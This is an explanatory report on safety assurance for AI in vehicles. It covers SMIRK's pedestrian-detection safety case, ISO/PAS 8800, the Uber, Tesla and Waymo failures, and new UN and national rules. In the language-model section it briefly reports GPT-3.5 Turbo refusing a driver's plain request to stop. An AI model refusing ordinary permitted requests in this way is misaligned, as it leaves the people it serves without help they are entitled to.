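| Measure, as a share of images or sequences | Written limit | DNN alone | DNN with autoencoder |
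|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrian missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in five images | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The DNN meets the limit on false positives only with the autoencoder. However, the autoencoder also rejects real pedestrians, which increases the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

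The last row shows a mistake in the safety case. The written requirement allows more than one miss in up to 1% of five-image sequences, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but neither version meets all the written requirements on the verification data. The DNN alone has too many false positives, and the version with the autoencoder has too many sequences with more than one miss.

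These figures may also understate how long the autoencoder's errors last. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. If the autoencoder rejects a pedestrian 45 metres away, the car will not brake for them at 30 metres either. The team considered this behaviour acceptable because the ODD allows only one object at a time.

### Results by subgroup

The verification team also reported results for several subgroups. Its data contained three human figures, a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a boy, so each of the first three rows below gives results for only one figure.

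| Subgroup | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the DNN | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 67,569 | 74 | 87 |
| Men | 67,609 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Children | 67,534 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| People at the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

Borg and colleagues checked children separately and found a miss rate of only 0.81% within 50 metres. Children appear to be the most serious problem when misses at all distances are counted, but 4,035 of the 4,329 misses occurred at more than 80 metres, beyond the range of the requirements.

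They did not publish the same check for the construction worker. Adding the autoencoder caused 2,762 extra misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. If the three figures appeared about equally often within that distance, each was in about 29,000 images, and the system missed the construction worker in roughly 9% of them. That would be above the 7% limit, even though the average for all three figures was 3.2%.

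The cause may be clothing that differs from anything in the training images. The data include only one man, so the effects of sex and clothing cannot be separated. The team had balanced the data by sex and age with Swedish accident statistics in mind, but eight figures are too few to represent these groups.

### Tests of the complete brake

For the system tests, the team used pairwise testing to choose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations. Another 13 scenarios used cones, cubes and other simple shapes. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values.

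In the original 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK started braking at the first image after the TTC fell below four seconds, and it avoided 23 collisions. It never braked for a shape. The construction worker appeared in four of the pedestrian scenarios, and SMIRK braked each time. Four tests are too few to rule out the weakness, since a system that failed in 9% of independent encounters would still have a 69% chance of passing all four.

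The two collisions did not count as failures, because the tests only required SMIRK to start braking. In one of them, a person 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit them at 15.99 m/s. If the person ran at 3 m/s and the car braked immediately at 8 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 3.4 m/s. Either the brakes took effect almost at the moment of impact or the recorded speed is wrong. A pass criterion based on impact speed would have exposed the problem.

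Offline results can also make the system's behaviour look worse than it is. The team counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half of their combined area. One false positive was a box around part of a real pedestrian, with an overlap of 30%. Braking would have been the right response if that person had been in the car's path.

### A clear day and at most one pedestrian

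All these results apply to an asphalt road through open fields in clear daylight, with the sun overhead. The car drives at no more than 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Dusk, rain, a parked car and a second pedestrian are all outside the ODD.

The team chose a narrow operational design domain (ODD) so that they could finish the safety case, which was still large. Adding dusk to the ODD would require changing the data requirements, adding new images and verifying both networks again.

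Borg and colleagues describe several lessons from the project:

- Simulated data contain few surprises. Nothing appears in an image unless someone scripts it, so the DNN sees little variety in the objects it should ignore. The team had to add images of cylinders before the DNN could reliably tell simple shapes from people.
- People misunderstand the measures. New team members found it hard to see how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive, so the project needed internal training.
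- Choosing the best model involves a judgement about safety. YOLOv5 normally gives most weight to how precisely the boxes fit. The team used only the simpler 50% overlap measure because it was easier to explain.
- The autoencoder's input matters. With the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not a cone on the road. The team gave it only the area around the detected object, and switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres because its results there were unreliable.

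The simulator also limits the evidence. The car stood still while the team generated the training images, and every simple shape had the same basic radar signature. More realistic radar echoes might have changed the system tests. The team acknowledges the radar limitation and is uncertain how much of the safety case would apply to a real vehicle.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

AMLAS is a general method for autonomous systems, while ISO/PAS 8800 is for AI in series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. Abbaspour and colleagues describe its main addition as a safety lifecycle for the AI system. Developers start an assurance argument and derive safety requirements, then manage the data, build the model, and verify and validate it. After release, they monitor the system for new risks, and any modified version must be approved again before it returns to the road.

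Developers derive the requirements partly from the input space, the range of inputs the AI system may receive. For a pedestrian detector, this could include distances, postures, lighting and camera noise. Each safety requirement must be traceable to the data requirements, and vice versa. If monitoring shows that the detector misses people with umbrellas, developers can trace the problem to a gap in the data and add a requirement to fill it.

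Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate the process for a system that checks whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. Their illustrative requirements include 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. The system must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. At that minimum rate, if each score counts as a classification, the system makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. Developers who tested only for 99% accuracy could therefore accept a system that makes 1,800 times as many errors as the ten-hour limit allows.

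### A battery charge estimator

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a DNN that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can release gas or overheat uncontrollably.

The study applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the DNN and ISO 26262 to the conventional software that prepares the DNN's inputs. ISO 26262 also covers a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. If the monitor cannot catch every dangerous failure, the DNN must meet some of the safety requirements itself.

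The researchers tested the DNN by fixing single bits of its voltage, current and temperature inputs at 0 or 1. The inputs were 64-bit numbers scaled between 0 and 1. For example, fixing the eleventh bit at 1 would turn a reading of 0.4 into 1.6, which a range check could reject, but fixing the twelfth bit at 0 would turn it into 0.2, which would pass.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates. Temperature faults had the least effect, even in tests where they changed the input most. Engineers therefore could not judge how dangerous a fault was from how much it changed the input alone.

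These tests support only a small part of a safety case. The recordings covered a battery discharging at 25 °C, but the most serious hazard arises during charging. Skoglund and colleagues also did not test the monitor. A safety case would still need evidence that the monitor stops a charging battery from overheating when the estimate is wrong.

### Language models in vehicles

Large language models cause further difficulties because carmakers usually buy them from companies that trained them for general use. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined a system that turns a driver's spoken requests into driving commands. They gave 30 requests to each of four models.

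When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recogniser returned no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left. Even with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the fastest model, the complete system took 1.8 seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres in that time. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the longest delay was 105 seconds.

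Feakins and colleagues drew a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) argument for the system and marked the claims they could not support. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which includes whether an AI system does what people intend. It suggests measures such as adversarial testing and training the model on human feedback. A carmaker can do the testing but often has no access to the training process or data. The researchers also found that existing solutions for delays under SOTIF are incomplete.

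Thirty requests spoken into a laptop show that such failures can happen, but not how often they would occur on the road. Newer models may respond faster, but a carmaker would still lack access, so it would need evidence from the model's supplier or an independent safeguard that can stop the car without the model.

### From guidance to numerical targets

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating complete automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. A safety argument for a DNN, developed under ISO/PAS 8800, could form one part of the safety case for a vehicle with such a system.

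ISO has begun work on more detailed rules for AI. It started two technical reports on 2 June 2026, which are listed in DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). ISO also plans a series of full international standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will cover general requirements.

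In September 2026, China announced an international standard for AI safety in cars, with Chinese and US experts jointly leading the project. The aim is to turn general principles into measurable targets, according to the Chinese state media report *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among AI subsystems in different scenarios.

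If ten subsystems shared the budget equally and any one of them could cause an incident, each would be allowed one failure per 100,000 hours. By the rule of three, supporting the overall target at 95% confidence would take 30,000 hours without an incident, and supporting each subsystem's share would take 300,000 hours without a failure.

The target means little without a definition of an incident. At an average of 50 km/h, 10,000 hours of driving cover 500,000 kilometres. One unnecessary handover to the driver in that distance might be acceptable, but one crash would be worse than the US human average that Kalra and Paddock used, about one reported crash per 850,000 kilometres. The announcement gives no ISO number, so it is unclear whether the project belongs to the planned series.

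### Do safety cases reveal gaps or hide them?

Critics argue that people writing a safety case will look for evidence that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She recommended that engineers instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the aircraft's serious design flaws. The people responsible had missed it because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the safety case as paperwork.

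Defenders reply that outsiders can check an explicit argument. SMIRK's safety case supports both views. Its developers recorded a pass against the wrong limit and overlooked the construction worker, but readers can find both problems because the requirements and detailed results are public. Few commercial safety cases are so open. Although SMIRK's braking was only simulated, industry partners worried about liability, and the team removed most of the information about which partner had done what.

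Independence is one of several methods assessors use to counter bias. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 requires the person who assesses functional safety to be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over release. SMIRK's verification engineers had no part in developing the model, but they belonged to the same research project and co-wrote the SMIRK paper, so their independence did more to protect the test data from bias than to protect the conclusions.

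Another method is to write down reasons why a claim might be false. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call these "defeaters" in Assurance 2.0, their approach to safety cases. For the claim that SMIRK detects all types of pedestrian, one defeater might be "the autoencoder rejects people in unfamiliar clothing". Developers then have to find evidence against the defeater, change the system or leave the doubt visible in the safety case. This works only if someone thinks of the right defeater and has enough authority to insist on an answer.

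Reviewers can also estimate how many problems they have missed. The SMIRK team did this with capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 problems in a document and another finds 10, with six in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four probably remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. If both reviewers believe that the system is safe, they will tend to overlook the same problems, and the estimate will be too low.

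## What have failures on public roads shown?

Accident investigators start from a failure and work backwards, so they can find weaknesses that a developer's safety argument left out. Three US cases have detailed official records: a 2018 death in Tempe, Arizona; a series of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust; and driverless Waymo cars that entered freeway roadworks in 2026. The Tempe investigation is complete, but investigators were still collecting evidence on the Tesla crashes in the summer of 2026. The best account of the Waymo incidents is the company's own recall filing.

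### Tempe: one person, many labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running a test version of Uber's automated driving system (ADS) hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street-lit road. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 71 km/h, and she was crossing from its left. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists these labels and predictions:

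| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
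| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. Each time the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, which would have shown that the woman was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to pedestrians. The system could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled the woman as one.

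The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. To prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, such as ghost braking, Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second so that it could check the danger or the operator could take over. The operator received no alert during that second. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. It could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

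Besides the one-second delay, Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. If it had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the woman at roughly 56 km/h. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash (20 m/s² each second), the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h. An earlier prediction would have helped far more, because 2.5 seconds before impact the car was about 47 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's original limits.

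The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and it handled the emergency as Uber had designed it to. In SOTIF terms, the crash therefore involved functional insufficiencies (the NTSB's term is "functional limitations"), not a malfunction. The misclassification was an insufficiency of performance, while the rules for tracking, for crossing pedestrians and for braking were insufficiencies of specification.

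An offline test on single images might have shown that the classifier had trouble with people pushing bicycles. But the system tracked the woman until the impact, so it would have scored almost perfectly on a test that checked only whether it detected an object. Some testers might also have accepted "bicycle" as a correct label. No single image could have revealed that the system was discarding her earlier positions, because that failure, like a run of missed detections, appears only across a sequence of images.

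A closed-loop test with someone pushing a bicycle across the road could have exposed the problem if it included the real classifier. A simulator that supplied a correct list of objects would have hidden the weakness, because the label would have stayed constant. Engineers could also have run a much simpler test of the tracking software alone, using a scripted object that moves steadily sideways while its label keeps changing. Testing in other light might have made less difference, because radar and lidar don't depend on street lighting and both detected the woman more than five seconds before impact.

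Uber had also disabled a possible backup, Volvo's own emergency brake, whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its brake active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Uber simulated the crash with its software from September 2018, and the simulated car braked in time. Tests with other walking speeds, objects and sequences of labels would have been stronger evidence that the new software was safe, because its developers already knew about the crash.

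### Tesla: cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains responsible. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

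Tesla began developing an update to the visibility check in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led it to under-report such crashes. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* cites a Reuters report that the agency is examining six more possibly related crashes.

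On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA (2026) estimates that it covers 3.2 million vehicles. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, the agency still called the problem an "alleged defect" and gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. It asked for:

- the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
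- the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in the data used to train and test the visibility check
- how often the check was right, missed poor visibility or raised a false alarm
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime

NHTSA also asked whether several public statements were accurate, including a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes such claims has less reason to watch the road in fog.

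NHTSA's findings concern working cameras whose view was impaired, so a functional insufficiency is more likely than a malfunction, though the agency has not used that classification. Two insufficiencies seem to combine, one in detecting vehicles and one in recognising poor visibility. If both functions use the same cameras, the two are unlikely to be independent. Fog that hides a vehicle may also make the visibility check fail, and it obscures the driver's view as well.

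Image tests could have exposed much of this problem, because a single image can reveal either a missed vehicle or an unrecognised loss of visibility. The test set would need enough images with glare, fog and dust, and testers would have to report the results for those images separately. Track tests in clear air, such as the night tests of production brakes, would not have exposed the problem.

Testing whether the warning comes in time requires a scenario, such as a car entering fog at 100 km/h with 100 metres of visibility and a stationary vehicle blocking the lane. A driver who needs two seconds to look up and start braking travels 56 metres before braking and another 48 metres while stopping, or 104 metres in total. Even a warning when the stationary vehicle becomes visible would be too late, so the system has to warn the driver when the car enters the fog, before that vehicle is visible.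 But if it warns about every patch of haze, drivers may learn to ignore it.

### Waymo: closed freeway lanes

Waymo had similar failures before and after a software update. In the table, the events from April to June come from the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The November events come from a statement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

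| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the affected software and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| Early November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101, and another appears to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break |
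| 11 November | California bars Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on freeways |

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated incursions. Its restriction will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

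The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to Waymo, a car could drive into roadworks because it gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, because it did not recognise the roadworks, or both. The first is a planning problem, which can occur even if the car detects the cones, and the second is a perception problem. Waymo left the form's field for the cause empty, so the filing does not establish how much each contributed. A functional insufficiency is the most likely explanation, but a coding mistake could produce the same behaviour,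 in which case ISO 26262 would apply.

Waymo's update improved roadwork recognition, gave roadworks higher priority and made cars slow down if they might already be inside a closure. Cars entered another closure less than five months later, so the update did not remove the hazard. The public evidence does not show whether the cause was the same.

Later in November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem and knew of no related collisions or injuries.

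Image tests could have shown whether the DNN detected cones and closure signs, but not whether the car would give them priority. Testing that required a closed-loop scenario with both a closure and a competing hazard, such as a slow vehicle in the open lane, because a car might pass a test with the closure alone and still drive between the cones when it has something else to avoid. Replaying the May incidents could confirm that the update fixed those cases, but engineers would also have had to vary the signs, traffic, cone spacing and workers' positions to test it in others.

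An earlier recall more clearly shows the difference between detecting a hazard and responding to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross. An image test would have counted that detection as a success. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy. This narrowed the ODD while Waymo worked on the driving software.

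### How often did similar situations go well?

Incident records contain failures but usually leave out similar situations that the system handled correctly. Seven incursions on 18 May would mean a failure rate of 7% if Waymo's cars passed 100 closures that day, but 0.07% if they passed 10,000. Both rates might be unacceptable where people are working on the road, but they would point to different weaknesses and require different amounts of testing.

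Mileage alone is not enough to estimate the risk of a particular situation. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that count does not show how often they met a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, let alone one pushing a bicycle. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD switched on. To estimate the risk in fog, the agency would also need to know how many of those miles were driven in fog and how often drivers took over in time.

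A hazard can be entirely absent from crash statistics. A car that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone does not add to the count of injury crashes, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The incursions into roadworks are therefore compatible with Waymo's low rate of injury crashes on city streets.

Developers could fill this gap by recording every closure their cars encounter, including those the cars handle well. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 independent closures without an incursion to show with 95% confidence that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000. Seven cars running the same software past the same cones on one night are not seven independent tests, because a weakness that affects one car will probably affect the others.

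## What must manufacturers now show regulators?

US authorities acted on Tesla's and Waymo's failures after the cars were on the road. In many other markets, an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) places the main risk of faulty evidence before sale under this system of type approval, and after sale in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. New UN rules for automated driving systems (ADS) require evidence at both stages.

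### When a voluntary standard counts

ISO standards, including ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and contracts often do. If a carmaker orders perception software "developed to ASIL B", the supplier must follow the relevant parts of ISO 26262 or break the contract.

Product-compliance laws tend to refer to standards indirectly, typically by requiring development in line with the state of the art, which can mean a combination of research, standards and industry practice (Nolte and Salem, 2025). A manufacturer that ignored SOTIF would therefore need another convincing way to show that it had dealt with hazards such as low sun. Following SOTIF helps to show compliance but doesn't guarantee it, because developers choose their own acceptance criteria under the standard and an authority can find those criteria too weak.

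### Two UN rules and their legal force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which both cover driving automation Levels 3 to 5. They share a technical foundation but belong to different treaties (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The GTR falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the US, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

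Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notification dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) told the parties to the 1958 agreement that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, by 30 January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force that same day, except in countries that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a wait of roughly one month, which the notification contradicts.

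The GTR needed no such waiting period. The session report in *ADS* (2026), on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, records a consensus vote that included the US, China and the EU, with Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstaining. Countries are then expected to start their national procedures. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that finds it cannot incorporate the GTR must explain why to the forum in writing.

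Driver-assistance systems such as SMIRK fall outside both rules. Other UN regulations cover them, including No. 152 for emergency braking and No. 171 for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

### Five kinds of evidence

The examples in this table are illustrative and apply to a driverless taxi with a DNN that detects pedestrians.

| Requirement | What the manufacturer has to show | Example |
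|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audited procedures that cover the system's whole life | Records of who may block the release of a retrained DNN |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk | A claim about missed pedestrians at dusk, with the test results behind it |
| Testing | Results from simulation, test tracks and real roads | Simulated crossings, some of them repeated on a track with a dummy |
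| Credible test environments | What each environment can and cannot represent | Simulated and real detection distances compared in rain |
| Monitoring in service | A process for investigating and reporting safety-relevant events | Near misses traced to late detections |

Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data so that authorities can examine them.

The rules contain few numerical requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the draft GTR contains general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no quantitative performance limits. The overall benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under a proposed text for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, and no approach would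 be presumed better than another.

How the manufacturer models its careful driver can decide whether a car passes. In the parked-car scenario, an attentive driver at 50 km/h would hit a person who steps out 20 metres ahead, but one who had slowed to 30 km/h because of the parked cars would stop in time. If the modelled driver stays at 50 km/h, the ADS may hit this person and still match the benchmark.

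### Weather, the ODD and scenarios

Manufacturers must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, and show that their tests cover it. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main passages of Regulation 185 on coverage. In the safety case, manufacturers must explain how they selected scenarios and which "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge whether coverage of the ODD and its boundaries is reasonable. Assessors then consider the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests, so a gap in one may be acceptable if another fills it.

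Manufacturers must also document how they identify and generate scenarios, using recorded data, expert knowledge and random methods. The scenarios must include nominal situations, in which the car drives normally; critical situations, which require prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe; and failure situations, in which a fault affects the system. A pedestrian in front of a low sun would be a critical situation if the camera works, whereas a failed camera would be a failure situation. SOTIF evidence therefore mostly supports the nominal and critical scenarios, and ISO 26262 evidence mostly supports the failure scenarios.

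Coverage applies to the car's behaviour as well as the test conditions. A thousand simulated drives through fog would not show that the car stops for people in fog if nobody crosses the road in any of them.

For weather, these requirements go further than SOTIF in one respect, because an outside assessor examines the coverage target. But none of the passages Foretellix quotes sets a minimum sun angle or a minimum number of tests in rain, so the manufacturer still chooses the target.

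Road testing is one of the three required kinds of test, and it can reveal situations that nobody thought to include in a scenario catalogue. A large mileage total cannot replace an account of the conditions in which the car drove those miles, but Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far when it concludes that miles driven are not evidence.

Definitions also affect coverage. The regulation lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to a May 2026 session report. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user", and some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group postponed the question.

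In June 2026, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) listed a late amendment to the GTR that requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. ISO/PAS 34506, the scheme for qualifying virtual test environments, could supply part of that evidence.

Official guidance will explain many of these terms without adding obligations, but it is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date. Regulation 185 could therefore apply for about two months before manufacturers and assessors have final guidance.

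### Unsettled questions about DNNs

The UN rules are technology-neutral, which leaves some questions about DNNs open. Working papers from autumn 2026, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), show where governments see problems. Japan pointed out that end-to-end systems make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause, and proposed discussing whether they need separate requirements. The UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa.

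The Netherlands presented an "AI management system", under which authorities would examine how a company handles its data, model development, verification and changes. The proposal refers to ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard and is meant to avoid re-approving every model update. Carmakers would be spared a long wait after each retraining, but authorities would depend on the company's own judgement that the new DNN is no worse than the old one.

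Another UK paper considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the audits. The paper warns that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. If the ADS uses a DNN, a carmaker would also need to know whether a different camera position or windscreen invalidates the supplier's tests.

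A second phase of work is meant to deal with such issues, with draft amendments due by January 2029.

### The EU and its AI Act

The EU already had its own rule for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022). According to its recitals on EUR-Lex, the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios. EU law can incorporate a UN regulation either as a requirement for type approval or as an alternative to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

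The EU AI Act affects cars mainly through these type-approval rules. As adopted in 2024, the Act imposes obligations on high-risk AI, including AI used as a safety component. But Article 2 exempts products covered by certain existing laws, including the EU's two main type-approval regulations for vehicles, from most of these obligations. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under those two regulations.

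A carmaker doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for a DNN that detects pedestrians. Future type-approval rules could still require similar evidence. The Act's requirements cover risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and whether training data are sufficiently representative.

### China and the United States

China's mandatory national standard takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers cars, buses and trucks with Level 3 or 4 systems, but not automated parking, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the standard was based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions.

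In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), without prior approval from any authority. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026. Proposals to adapt FMVSS 102 and 135 to automated vehicles were still pending in July. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

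The US voted for the GTR, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not copy the text into its own regulations. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a safety case that an assessor has to judge. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a one-year public consultation on 31 July 2026, and possible chapters of the guidance include safety cases, verification and validation, and driving through roadworks. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

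### Fixed tests or safety cases?

A fixed test is easy to enforce. FMVSS 127, the US emergency-braking rule, specifies the mannequin, the speeds and the lighting, so any competent laboratory can repeat the test and should reach the same result. However, no list of tests can cover every situation an automated car will meet. If the list is public, a developer can also train a DNN on very similar scenes, and a pass is then little evidence of how the network handles other scenes.

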